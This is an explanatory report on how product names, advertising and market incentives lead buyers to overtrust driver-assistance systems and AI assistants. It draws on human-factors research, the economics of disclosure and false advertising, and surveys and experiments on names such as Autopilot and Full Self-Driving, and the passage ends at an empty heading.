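# Market incentives for AI developers to encourage overtrust

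## What overtrust is and how product claims produce it

Overtrust is trust in a system beyond what it can reliably do. People who overtrust an automated system tend to check it less than they should and miss its mistakes. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, described the problem decades ago in aircraft, ships and factories. It now also arises with cars that steer themselves, chatbots, and AI agents, which take actions to carry out multi-step tasks. Buyers will generally pay more for automation they can leave unsupervised, so a developer can gain when buyers underestimate how much supervision its product needs, while other people bear much of the harm from the resulting mistakes.

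Tesla sells a driver-assistance package called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which steers, controls speed, changes lanes and makes turns. On its support page, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, Tesla promises a car that can "drive itself almost anywhere under your active supervision", and the driver starts the system by tapping a button labeled "Start Self-Driving". On the same page, Tesla warns that the features do not make the vehicle autonomous and tells drivers, "Do not become complacent." Tesla is blunter in the owner's manual section *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations*. It requires a fully attentive driver at all times, lists construction zones, multi-lane turns, debris and pedestrians among the situations in which the driver may have to step in, and warns that the car "can suddenly swerve even when driving conditions appear normal".

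In July 2026 Tesla posted a video of Lois, a 93-year-old San Diego woman who uses its self-driving software to run errands and visit her family. She says she no longer has to wait for someone. *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* (Osmonbekov, 2026) contrasts the video with the requirement that Lois watch the road. Brian White, a personal injury lawyer interviewed for the article, argued that slower reactions, vision loss or memory problems might make an older person want such a car, but also make that person "a poor backup for the software". White has a professional interest in the question, but his point holds regardless, because the product works as intended only if a capable human is checking it.

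### Trust, reliance and calibration

Most later work on the subject takes its terms from two papers. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is a behaviour, such as letting a car steer or accepting an answer without checking it. Trust makes reliance more likely but does not determine it. An operator may trust a system and still leave it off because switching it on takes too much effort. Workload and people's confidence in their own skill can also affect whether they rely on a system.

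Lee and See describe a person's trust in a system as calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Trust that exceeds the system's capability is overtrust, and trust that falls short of it is distrust. Overreliance is the behaviour that overtrust leads to, such as accepting wrong outputs or failing to supervise.

A person can trust a system the right amount overall but too much or too little in particular situations. Lee and See call the degree to which trust distinguishes between a system's parts and modes functional specificity, and the degree to which it follows changes from moment to moment temporal specificity. A driver whose trust was well calibrated in both respects would relax a little on a clear, dry motorway and become more alert at an unprotected turn in low sun. A name like "Full Self-Driving" discourages these distinctions because the word "Full" covers every road and every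 hour.

The evidence that Lee and See review does not fit well with the idea that overtrust comes from gullible users. In a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, while the others caught 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what the system is doing. If so, the information people receive about a system deserves at least as much attention as their temperament.

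Lee and See divide that information into performance (what the automation does and has done), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). A new buyer has little experience of the performance and usually cannot inspect the process, but can learn the purpose much more easily because the seller announces it. Lee and See observe that operators who know the designer's intent tend to trust the automation to achieve it. A product name is a brief statement of purpose, and when it describes what the developer hopes the system will do one day, the buyer may think the system can already do it.

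Parasuraman and Riley had named the matching behaviours in 1997. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which leads people to monitor it poorly and make biased decisions. Lee and See's examples include the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who did not intervene when the automated navigation malfunctioned and let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Disuse is the neglect of automation that would have helped. Parasuraman and Riley also describe "abuse", in which designers and managers automate whatever they can and leave the remaining tasks to the human. Watching a car that steers itself fairly well is one of these leftover tasks.

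Disuse also causes harm, so frightening everyone is no remedy for overtrust. Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse to false alarms, which teach people to ignore a warning system that may one day be right. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost their benefits. Disuse is more serious on the road. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, credits driver-assistance technologies with helping to save lives, and thinks that partial and full automation could help some older and disabled people live independently. A driver who switches off automatic emergency braking out of a general distrust of car automation loses real protection.

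Tesla makes a stronger claim about its own system, saying that drivers using it have seven times fewer collisions. Even if the figure is right, it describes cars with a person supervising, so it supports using the software as the manual prescribes but doesn't show that drivers can safely look away.

### Who has to watch the road

Engineers use an agreed scale to state how much supervision a car's driving system needs. SAE International, an engineering standards body, first issued these levels of driving automation in 2014. The names below come from its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), and the duties come from *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a chart by the education group PAVE.

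| Level | SAE's name | What the feature does | Who watches the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No Driving Automation | Gives warnings or momentary help, such as emergency braking | The driver |
| 1 | Driver Assistance | Steers or controls speed | The driver |
| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | Steers and controls speed together | The driver |
| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | Drives under limited conditions | The system, but the human must drive when it requests |
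| 4 | High Driving Automation | Drives under limited conditions, as in a local driverless taxi | The system |
| 5 | Full Driving Automation | Drives everywhere, in all conditions | The system |

The most important distinction is between Level 2 and Level 3. A Level 2 system relies on the human to spot its mistakes, including those that come without any warning. At Level 3, the system has to detect when it has reached its limits and hand over control, and the person in the driver's seat is not driving until it does. A car that allows hands-free driving isn't necessarily Level 3, because the driver may still have to watch the road.

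How capable a car looks is a poor guide to how much attention its driver must pay. A new Mercedes-Benz system can take a car through city streets from starting point to destination, but Mercedes classes it as Level 2 and expects the driver to pay attention throughout, according to DeMattia's *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027*. Tesla's Full Self-Driving is also Level 2, although some owners use it for 95% of their trips, according to TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips*.

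SAE International assigns these roles according to a system's design, regardless of what people do in practice. In its own example, a driver who stops monitoring the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver, "even while s/he is neglecting it". This is sensible as engineering vocabulary, but it also lets a company offer something that feels very much like being driven, keep the Level 2 label, and leave the customer to catch all the errors.

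NHTSA tells American buyers that every vehicle now for sale needs the driver's full attention at all times. It also avoids the term "self-driving", which it considers too likely to cause confusion about what drivers still have to do. Carmakers are trying to offer systems that need less attention. *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ* (Walford, 2026) reports that General Motors plans to introduce an eyes-off system on that model. The headline calls the system "hands-off", although its selling point is that the driver can look away from the road. *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla now aims to offer unsupervised driving in customers' cars in the second quarter of 2027, and only in cars that join its robotaxi fleet.

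### Autonowashing, AI washing and the law's two categories

Liza Dixon, then a doctoral researcher working on driver assistance and trust, coined the word "autonowashing", modelling it on "greenwashing", the practice of making a company look more environmentally responsible than it is. Autonowashing is the gap between how companies and the media present vehicle automation and what the automation can actually do, including its "human supervision needs", in the wording Gizmodo quotes. *Autonowashing* (Dixon, 2020) argues that such descriptions change how users perceive and then use a system, and that the problem had continued partly because nobody had named it.

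The supervision part of the definition separates autonowashing from AI washing, a broader term for false or exaggerated claims about a company's use of AI or what its AI can do. A firm that sells an ordinary spreadsheet formula as "AI-powered" is AI washing. It cheats its customers or investors, but a customer who always checked the results may keep checking them. Autonowashing understates the human work that remains. The same advertisement can do both, but a carmaker could also describe its cameras and neural networks accurately and still be autonowashing if buyers come away thinking the car needs no supervision.

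Whether the law will intervene depends largely on whether a claim is misleading or mere puffery. A claim is misleading if it is likely to give a reasonable consumer a false belief, even if it is literally true. Puffery is vague praise ("the most exciting car you will ever own") that the law treats as opinion, because no reasonable buyer would rely on it. "Seven times fewer collisions" is plainly a factual claim that someone could check. Tesla's line that the software "can give you back your freedom", from a post about an 87-year-old driver, is harder to classify. On its own it is a slogan, but someone who can no longer drive safely may take it as a description of what the car does.

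An advertisement or product name can mislead people even when it makes no explicit claim or includes a qualifier. In 2016 Mercedes-Benz advertised its E-Class by asking, "Is the world truly ready for a vehicle that can drive itself?" Although the question asserted nothing, consumers complained that the advertisement was misleading, and Mercedes first resisted and then withdrew the campaign, according to The Next Web's *Autonowashing and the dangers of putting too much trust in 'self-driving' cars* (2020). Germany's transport ministry judged Tesla's product name "Full Self-Driving Supervised" misleading despite the word "Supervised", because the system does not take over the whole driving task. Tesla has since renamed the product in Europe, but not in the United States, according to Lambert's *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (2026).

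### From a claim to a cost

A product claim leads the user to believe that the system needs little supervision, so the user supervises it less. Sooner or later the system makes an error that an attentive person would have caught, but nobody catches it and someone is harmed.

Overtrust can make a driver-assistance system more dangerous even when the software stays the same. If a system makes *e* dangerous errors per mile and the driver catches a share *c* of them, the rate of uncaught errors is *e* × (1 − *c*). If a hypothetical system makes one such error every 10,000 miles, a driver who catches 99% of them misses one every million miles. A driver who has come to believe that the car can cope, and catches only 90%, misses one every 100,000 miles, which is ten times as often. To offset this, the developer would have to cut the system's error rate by 90%.

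Improvements in the software can make people less attentive. Parasuraman and Riley list the reliability and consistency of automation among the factors that affect how well people monitor it. A driver whose car has handled the last few thousand miles without trouble has new evidence for what the advertisement led them to believe, and very little practice at stepping in.

A misleading product claim does not always lead to overtrust, inattention or a crash. Some buyers discount advertising or read the manual. A camera that watches the driver's eyes can restore supervision whatever the driver believes, which is why Dixon, speaking to The Next Web, called driver monitoring "the final step in calibrating trust". A driver may also know that the car needs watching and pick up a phone anyway. This is overreliance without overtrust, and a more honest product name might not have prevented it. Showing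 that a claim caused a crash therefore requires more evidence than a misleading name and an inattentive driver.

Product claims can produce overtrust without a lie or any intention to deceive. Everything Lois says in the video may be true. A marketing team may choose a name because it sincerely expects the product to live up to it by next year, and journalists may repeat the name without the qualification. A company can also do nothing to correct a flattering belief that its customers formed on their own. The harm extends to people who never heard the claim, such as the pedestrian at the crossing, who never saw the video or agreed to supervise anything.

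*Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) raises similar concerns about AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. It distinguishes excessive dependence on these assistants from excessive trust in them, and links both to a loss of skills and to addiction. These harms build up slowly, unlike those of a collision, and mostly affect the user. Chalkidis and Søgaard see no apparent economic incentive for the companies to address them, especially when the remedy is to encourage people to use the product less.

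## Why markets can reward exaggeration and punish candour

A seller that admits its product needs close supervision might benefit from doing so, because buyers want to know and a reputation for honesty is worth money. For half a century, economists have studied when honesty is profitable, mostly using used cars, printers and hotel rooms as examples. Whether it is profitable depends on what buyers can find out for themselves and what they assume when sellers say nothing.

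### What buyers can find out

An information asymmetry exists when the seller knows more about a product's quality than the buyer does. The standard account is *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970), where the lemons are bad used cars. Owners know whether their cars are good, but buyers can't tell, so good and bad cars sell at the same price, which reflects the average car. Owners of the best cars therefore keep them, the average gets worse, and the price falls further.

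Akerlof gives a version in which the market disappears. Cars range evenly in quality from 0 to 2. Each car is worth its quality to its owner and 1.5 times its quality to a buyer. At a price *p* of up to 2, only owners whose cars are worth less than *p* will sell, so the average quality on offer is *p*/2. Buyers value that average at 3*p*/4, which is less than the price. A price above 2 doesn't help, because it brings out no better cars. Nobody trades, even though every car is worth more to buyers than to its owner.

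Dishonest selling has the same effect. Akerlof argues that its cost includes the honest business it drives out as well as the money cheated customers lose. Honest sellers also have a weak incentive to improve, because when buyers judge by the average, most of the reward for one good product goes to all sellers in the market. A developer who spends a year making an assistant more reliable may find it hard to charge for the work if customers can't distinguish the assistant from a rival's better-advertised one.

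Akerlof's buyers are wary, however. They know that some products are lemons, so they offer less, which is closer to distrust than to overtrust. Information asymmetry can explain why markets fail to reward good quality and candour, but exaggeration is profitable only if some buyers also fail to discount the product enough.

How easily they can correct that mistake depends on the kind of product. In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson separated search goods, which people can judge by inspecting them, from experience goods, which they can judge only after buying. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives clothes as an example of the first and wine as an example of the second. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, whose quality the buyer may be unable to judge even after buying. Car repair is the usual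 example, because the owner can tell that the car runs again but not whether it needed the new part.

An AI product is a mixture of all three. A free trial shows how fast a chatbot is and how it writes, and using it shows whether its spreadsheet formulas work. But someone who asks for a summary of a contract they have no time to read may never learn that the summary left out a clause. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) cites experimental evidence that people struggle to verify the quality of an algorithm's predictions both before and after using them, and that explanations can make this worse.

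The amount of supervision a product needs is especially hard to learn from experience, because the failures that matter are rare. Suppose a driver-assistance system makes a dangerous error once every 50,000 miles on average, and its owner drives 12,000 miles a year. About 79% of such owners will see none in their first year, so their experience will seem to confirm an exaggerated claim.

### Why silence should give a bad product away

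In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that markets can solve this problem without a law requiring disclosure, through a process economists call unravelling. In a simple example, five sellers have products with quality scores from 1 to 5, and buyers pay in proportion to the score they expect. If no seller publishes test results, buyers pay for the average, which is 3. The sellers with scores of 4 and 5 can earn more by publishing theirs. The remaining products then average 2, so the seller with a 3 publishes too. That lowers the average to 1.5, which gives the seller with a 2 a reason to publish. Only the worst seller stays silent, and buyers can infer its score from that silence.

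It is an elegant argument, and it relies on a good deal being true:

- The seller knows the product's quality. AI developers test their systems before release, but customers then use them on tasks and in conditions that nobody tested.
- Buyers can verify what the seller discloses, or can count on the law to punish lies. For rare failures and for advice that the user can't check, verification may take years or never happen.
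- Disclosure is cheap. Publishing a sentence costs almost nothing, but convincing people that it is true can be expensive.
- Quality fits on one scale. A chatbot may be excellent at translation and unreliable on drug doses, which leaves its developer free to publish the flattering result.
- Buyers notice what is missing and assume the worst.

None of these holds fully for AI products, and the failures reinforce each other. Selective disclosure is probably the most damaging. Erlei and colleagues point out that AI suppliers can highlight favourable benchmarks and under-report limitations, safety risks and poor performance on unfamiliar data. Buyers might wonder why a company published no figures at all, but they have less reason to ask about a missing score when they are shown an impressive one for accuracy.

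The cost of disclosure can also put honest developers at a disadvantage. *Regulating Product Communication* (Janssen and Roy, 2019) lists several sources of this cost: mass advertising is expensive, technical attributes take work to explain, and someone has to pay for the outside certificates that buyers find more credible than social media posts. An honest developer has to bear these costs to be believed, while a rival that exaggerates does not if customers already believe its claims.

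In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a laboratory game in which a sender held private information and chose whether to disclose it to a receiver, who then acted on what they had or hadn't been told. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not suspicious enough when senders disclosed nothing. How much senders withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and on average those expectations were accurate.

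The receivers kept making this mistake when they didn't get repeated feedback. In a laboratory, experimenters can provide that feedback by revealing the hidden information after every round. The owner of a car that fails once every 50,000 miles gets very little feedback, and someone taking advice they can't check may get none. A game with small stakes can't show how suspicious a car buyer or a hospital would be, but people using real products often have less opportunity to learn than the receivers did in the experiment.

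### Why a rival may keep quiet

*Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) shows why companies may not expose a drawback that a competitor hides, even though they seem to have every reason to. The paper examines charges that customers overlook, such as the cost of printer ink. Ink can cost ten times as much as the printer over the printer's life, yet in one survey the paper cites, only 3% of owners said they knew the printing cost when they bought the machine.

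In their example, a hotel room costs $100 to supply. Hilton advertises it at $80 and recovers the other $20 from inattentive guests who spend it on parking, telephone calls and room service, which are assumed to cost Hilton nothing. A rival called Transparent charges $100 with free extras and considers running advertisements that warn people about Hilton's charges.

Suppose the advertisements work perfectly. An educated guest knows to bring a mobile phone and eat elsewhere, which is $10 worth of inconvenience. Staying at Hilton therefore costs this guest $80 plus that $10, still less than the $100 Transparent charges. The campaign helps Hilton's customers and costs Hilton money, but it doesn't win Transparent any bookings. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing". It arises even when advertising is free and many firms compete, so more competition or cheaper communication won't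 necessarily fix it.

This model is about prices that customers can avoid, and it does not transfer directly to safety. Hilton's educated guests stay because the inattentive guests subsidise their rooms. A carmaker doesn't usually earn a fee when a driver fails to watch the road. If one company's system needed much less supervision than its rival's, the company could win customers by exposing the difference.

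A rival has less to gain from pointing out a drawback that its own product shares. Every Level 2 system needs a driver who watches the road, and every chatbot makes some errors that its users must catch. A company that spends money telling the public this will make people warier of the whole category, including its own product, and some may decide they don't want the technology at all. The mechanism differs from the hotel example, but the company similarly pays to educate customers while others get the benefit.

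### What happens when buyers get better information

If sellers won't disclose enough voluntarily, a regulator could require them to. Erlei and colleagues tested how people choose between AI systems under different disclosure rules. They recruited 330 people online and gave each 30 decisions: ten on whether a skin image showed signs of cancer, ten on whether to approve a loan, and ten on whether a hotel review was genuine. For each decision, participants could answer themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. The set of systems changed every round, so nobody could find a good one and keep using it.

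Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad. Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others saw an accuracy score, which was only partly informative because a third of the bad systems also scored high. These had performed well in tests but had learned from poor data, so they failed on new cases. A further group of 30 people, all facing nine bad systems, also saw a data-quality score and could identify the one good system with certainty.

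The percentages in this table follow from those settings. Erlei and colleagues measured the gains, which are per set of ten decisions. Each correct answer earned 30 coins.

| Bad systems in ten | Chance that a system picked at random is right | Chance that a system with a high accuracy score is right | Gain from showing accuracy scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67.5% | 80.6% | 36.4 coins |
| 6 | 45.0% | 65.0% | 23.8 coins |
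| 9 | 22.5% | 33.8% | 8.0 coins (not statistically significant) |

With three bad systems, the accuracy score was worth a little more than one extra correct answer in ten. With six, it offset most of the damage from doubling the number of bad systems. It helped people choose better systems but had no clear effect on how often they delegated. Across the groups that saw no scores or only accuracy scores, people delegated about 60% of decisions when three systems were bad, 48% when six were, and 33% when nine were.

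The last figure is a clear case of overreliance. Based on earlier studies, Erlei and colleagues assumed that people would be right about 55% of the time without help. With nine bad systems in the pool, delegating was therefore a mistake even for someone who used the accuracy score perfectly. When only three were bad, people delegated too little. Participants who saw no scores overestimated the number of bad systems when there were few and underestimated it when there were many, and 30 rounds of feedback did little to correct them.

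People still made mistakes when full disclosure removed the uncertainty. The 30 participants who could always find the good system delegated only 57.7% of their decisions to AI, although that system was right 90% of the time. Compared with delegating everything, this cost them an average of 147 coins each, roughly a fifth of what they could have earned. Erlei and colleagues suggest that participants may have been overconfident, wanted to stay in control, or still distrusted AI, but the experiment didn't test these explanations. An honest developer's customers may therefore use a good product less than they should, even when they know it is good.

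The experiment had no real sellers, so it tests buyers' choices but not sellers' conduct. Prices were fixed, the scores were true, and no company could exaggerate, withhold a score or leave the market. Participants also had to accept a system's answer or do the work themselves. They could not check the answer first, so the study measures how well people choose a system but not how well they supervise one.

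### What exaggeration earns

A seller can earn more by exaggerating than by being honest, even if the exaggeration drives some buyers away. Suppose a product costs nothing to produce, and 1,000 people would each pay 60 for it if it were described honestly. If the seller claims that it needs no supervision, 70% of them believe the claim and will pay 100, while the other 30% don't buy. The seller earns 1,000 × 60 = 60,000 by being honest and 700 × 100 = 70,000 by exaggerating.

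The seller gains 10,000 by exaggerating. If a regulator has a 10% chance of catching the seller, a fine of 10,000 has an expected cost of only 1,000. To deter the seller, the fine must exceed 10,000 ÷ 0.1 = 100,000, which is more than the product's entire revenue. Making the seller refund every customer wouldn't be enough either, because the refunds would have an expected cost of 7,000, leaving the seller 3,000 ahead. In general, a fine *F* deters the seller only if *p* × *F* is greater than *N* × (*s* × *w* − *v*), where *p* is the probability of being caught, *N* is the number of buyers, *s* is the share of buyers who believe the exaggeration, *w* is the exaggerated price and *v* is the honest price.

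The result is sensitive to the share of people who believe the claim:

| Share who believe the claim | Revenue from exaggerating | Gain over honesty | Fine needed at a 10% chance of being caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50,000 | −10,000 | None |
| 60% | 60,000 | 0 | None |
| 70% | 70,000 | 10,000 | More than 100,000 |
| 80% | 80,000 | 20,000 | More than 200,000 |
| 90% | 90,000 | 30,000 | More than 300,000 |

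Below 60%, exaggeration loses money because it puts off too many sceptics, so the seller has a selfish reason to be honest. Above 60%, each extra ten points adds 100,000 to the fine needed to deter exaggeration. Catching more offenders works just as well as fining them more. If the chance of being caught rose from 10% to 50%, a fine of just over 20,000 would deter the seller in the original example.

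So far the harm has fallen on customers. The 700 believers each paid 100 for something worth 60, losing 28,000 in total. The 300 who walked away missed a product that was worth its honest price. The seller gained 10,000, so society is 18,000 worse off.

Now suppose that the believers also supervise the product less, and that their inattention causes other people, such as pedestrians, an average of 30 worth of harm per sale. That adds 21,000 to society's losses, bringing them to 39,000, but the seller still earns 70,000 by exaggerating and 60,000 by being honest. If the seller had to pay for that harm, it would earn only 49,000 by exaggerating, and honesty would be more profitable even without a fine. In this example, the seller would need to bear only about 14.30 of harm per sale for honesty to be more profitable.

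Economists use the term moral hazard when the people who could prevent a loss don't bear it. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) apply it to AI in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk, in three rounds in late 2025. The experts judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable, but gave developers of general-purpose AI, governments and other governing bodies the most responsibility for dealing with the risks. These are opinions about AI risks in general, so they can't establish how much harm from overtrust developers don't bear, but they do suggest that specialists recognise the gap in the example in the industry.

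Competition does not necessarily protect buyers. Suppose an honest company in the same market faces a rival that exaggerates. Believers think the rival's product is worth 40 more, so the honest company would have to charge over 40 less to win them. Otherwise it is left with the 300 sceptics, who bring in 18,000 at the honest price, so it has a strong reason to exaggerate too. Once every company exaggerates, price competition may remove the extra profit but leave buyers deceived. The textbook chapter *Asymmetric Information* gives the example of a worthless insect repellent whose producers compete until their fraud earns them nothing, while their customers still waste their money.

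### When reputation keeps sellers honest

The calculation covers a single round of sales, but most companies hope to keep selling after that. Akerlof saw brand names as one answer to the lemons problem, because a brand lets disappointed customers retaliate by not buying again. He also listed guarantees, which move the risk of poor quality to the seller, and professional licences.

Reputation can deter exaggeration without a regulator. Suppose the same seller operates for many years and values each year's profit at 90% of the same profit a year earlier. Honest sales that earn 60,000 a year are then worth 600,000 in total. If exaggeration earns 70,000 a year but carries a 10% chance each year that the public finds out and stops buying for good, it is worth only about 368,000.

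That result depends on customers leaving. If the exposed seller goes back to honest advertising and keeps 90% of its honest sales, exaggeration is worth about 624,000 and is again the better plan. The two plans break even when the seller keeps about 81%. A company may well keep more than that if its customers have no better alternative or blame themselves for the failure. Drivers who use driver assistance can easily blame themselves, since the manual told them to pay attention.

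Heavy spending on advertising can also signal quality. A company that expects customers to be disappointed has little reason to spend a lot to attract them once, so an expensive campaign suggests that the company expects them to return. Janssen and Roy note that this argument applies to experience goods that people buy repeatedly and whose quality stays the same. It doesn't cover credence goods, markets in which customers keep changing, or products whose quality varies over time.

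By that standard, reputation should work fairly well for a coding assistant that a programmer uses all day and can cancel at the end of the month. The programmer sees many of its errors quickly, although a hidden security flaw may take longer to surface. Reputation should work much less well for a car, which owners replace only after several years and whose dangerous errors most of them never see. Software updates weaken reputation in both cases, because last year's experience may have been with a system that no longer exists. Pedestrians aren't the ones buying the car, so their injuries affect the seller's reputation only if customers hear about them and care.

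Published scores give companies a reason to improve, but some will find it easier to raise their scores without improving. Erlei and colleagues cite research in which prominent hygiene grades improved restaurants' practices and moved customers towards cleaner restaurants. They also cite a case in which public report cards for health-care providers led providers to select patients by risk.

### When a fine does more harm than good

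Heavier penalties could make exaggeration less profitable when sellers don't pay for the harm it causes and buyers are credulous, but some economic models complicate the case for them. The most relevant is in *False Advertising* (Rhodes and Wilson, 2018), which studies a single seller that knows whether its product is good or bad and faces a penalty for falsely claiming that it is good. Buyers in the model are rational and know the size of the penalty.

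If the penalty for lying is large, nobody lies and buyers can believe every claim. If it is very small, the seller of a bad product always lies, so buyers ignore advertising and rely on their prior expectations. In between, the seller of a bad product lies some of the time, and buyers trust the claims somewhat because they know that lying is risky. Rhodes and Wilson therefore find that a tougher penalty makes false advertisements rarer but also more credible. In the worked example, a penalty that raised the share of believers from 70% to 80% would double the fine needed to deter the seller.

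In this model, false advertising harms buyers by persuading some of them to buy too much at too high a price. It also helps them by making everyone more doubtful about quality claims, which forces a seller with market power to lower its prices. The benefit can outweigh the harm when most products are good or when even the bad ones are decent. A policymaker who cares only about buyers would then choose a penalty low enough to allow some false advertising.

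Rhodes and Wilson mention the manufacturer of the painkiller Nurofen, which marketed four "specific" painkillers in Australia at twice the price of its effectively identical standard product. It paid a fine of 6 million Australian dollars, though by one estimate the strategy brought in 45 million. Since the pills did no physical harm, the model could justify such a moderate fine, depending on the exact figures.

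The argument for tolerating some exaggeration might apply to an AI writing tool that is less witty than advertised, but it is much weaker for a claim that encourages a driver to look away from the road. Rhodes and Wilson find that in many cases buyers do best with no false advertising, including when the low-quality product is particularly damaging or unsafe. Their model also counts only the seller and its customers, and it assumes that buyers are rational. Including harm to bystanders or more credulous buyers would strengthen the case for deterrence.

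Janssen and Roy conclude that low fines are always worse than none, and that high fines help only when telling the truth convincingly is fairly cheap. In their model, two competing companies can communicate quality through their prices as well as through advertising. Without fines, buyers ignore the advertising and judge by price, and some end up with the worse product even when the better one is available. A modest fine makes claims of high quality credible enough that good companies feel they must pay to advertise or certify their quality. Some buyers still choose the worse product, however, so society gains too little to justify the extra spending.

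Nobody lies in Janssen and Roy's main model, so it is little help in estimating how many false claims a fine would prevent. It does highlight the cost of proving an honest claim, which a regulator could reduce by setting standard tests or a common label. It also gives a reason why honest companies may not welcome enforcement. Fines on false claims can make competition so much fiercer that good and bad sellers both earn less, and Janssen and Roy suggest that this may lead a whole industry to lobby against the fines.

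## How names and advertisements change what users believe

Exaggeration is profitable only if enough buyers believe it, so a seller's incentive to exaggerate depends partly on how people interpret product names and advertisements. Most of the evidence comes from driver assistance, where researchers can check people's beliefs against what the driver actually has to do.

### What people infer from a name

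*What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) reports a 2018 telephone survey of 2,005 American drivers by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit research group. Interviewers gave each driver two of five Level 2 system names, chosen at random, and asked which activities would be safe with each system switched on, without saying which company made it or what it did. The names were Autopilot (Tesla), Super Cruise (Cadillac), ProPilot Assist (Nissan), Driving Assistant Plus (BMW) and Traffic Jam Assist (Audi and Acura).

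In a survey about the names of automated driving systems, 48% of people asked about Autopilot thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other four names, according to IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019). Six percent thought they could safely take a nap with Autopilot on, compared with 3% for the others. Autopilot had the highest figure for every activity, while the other names differed less from one another. About 800 people judged each name, so a gap of 15 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

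The word alone may not explain the gap. Autopilot was already famous in 2018, and some respondents must have known that it was Tesla's. Reputation can affect trust separately from a name. Cui, Tu and Itoh (2023) found in *Effects of brand and brand trust on initial trust* that drivers who trusted car brands more also had more initial trust in fully automated driving.

A newer survey also covers "Full Self-Driving". *What Does It Mean?* (Moss, Behailu and Jordan, 2026) reports the answers of 2,186 people aged 16 to 75, whom the polling company Ipsos surveyed online for the UK's Department for Transport in March 2025. Ipsos asked how much attention a driver needs to pay when each feature is on. All five are driver-assistance features, so the right answer is full attention. The last column is calculated from the published figures and leaves out people who said they didn't know.

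| Name | No attention | Some attention | Full attention | Don't know | Wrong, among those who gave an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Self-Driving | 12% | 32% | 33% | 23% | 57% |
| Full Self-Driving (Supervised) | 4% | 39% | 36% | 21% | 55% |
| Autopilot | 7% | 35% | 35% | 23% | 55% |
| SuperCruise | 5% | 25% | 34% | 36% | 47% |
| BlueCruise | 4% | 23% | 27% | 47% | 49% |

Overall, 44% of people were wrong about Full Self-Driving and 26% were wrong about BlueCruise, Ford's system. Much of that 18-point difference arises because so many people didn't know what BlueCruise was. Among those who gave an answer, the difference was about eight points. A bold name seems to make people both more willing to guess and more likely to guess wrong.

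Some people would probably have answered wrongly whatever the name. Ipsos also described a car on a motorway with ordinary cruise control, which only holds a set speed, and 27% of people were wrong about that too. The survey explained "some attention" as meaning that the driver must be ready to take over in some situations, so a fairly careful driver might have chosen it. Misreading the question less easily explains the answers of the 12% who thought Full Self-Driving needs no attention at all.

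But they were reading the name in its normal sense. *"Self-Driving" Means Self-Driving* (2025) documents a broad consensus among regulators and developers, including Tesla, that the term correctly refers only to systems whose users don't need to pay attention.

### One car with two descriptions

In *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, Singer and Jenness (2020) tested what happens once people learn more about a system and drive it, which surveys about names can't measure. They studied 90 drivers from the Washington area for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American research charity. Half of the drivers learned about a system called "DriveAssist" from materials that stressed its limitations and the driver's responsibility. The others learned about "AutonoDrive" from materials that stressed its capabilities and how much work it would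 save. Both names referred to Cadillac's Super Cruise, in a car with its logos covered, and both groups received the same basic safety information.

All but two of the 90 understood that they had to keep paying attention to the road. But when Singer and Jenness described eight possible collisions, including one with a deer walking towards the lane, the AutonoDrive group was more confident in all eight that the car would avoid the crash by itself. The car probably wouldn't have avoided most of them. The AutonoDrive group was also more willing to eat or hold a phone conversation while driving with the system.

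Each participant then drove about 31 miles on a motorway with a researcher in the passenger seat. In the sections of video the researchers analysed, the AutonoDrive drivers had their hands off the wheel 88% of the time, compared with 77% for the DriveAssist drivers. The gap was wider near the start of the drive, at 81% to 61%. Super Cruise permits hands-free driving, so these figures measure confidence rather than misuse.

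The experiment tested a whole style of marketing, so the effect of the name can't be separated from that of the other elements. During in-person demonstrations, for example, the researcher kept his hands near the wheel when he presented DriveAssist. When he presented AutonoDrive, he raised them dramatically, relaxed his posture and personally vouched for the system.

Afterwards, 42% of the AutonoDrive group said the name made the system sound more capable than it was, compared with 11% of the DriveAssist group. Singer and Jenness suggest that branding may influence even people who recognise that it is misleading. That is possible, but because they compared whole groups, the 42% who thought the name exaggerated may not be the same people who overestimated the system.

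### What experience teaches

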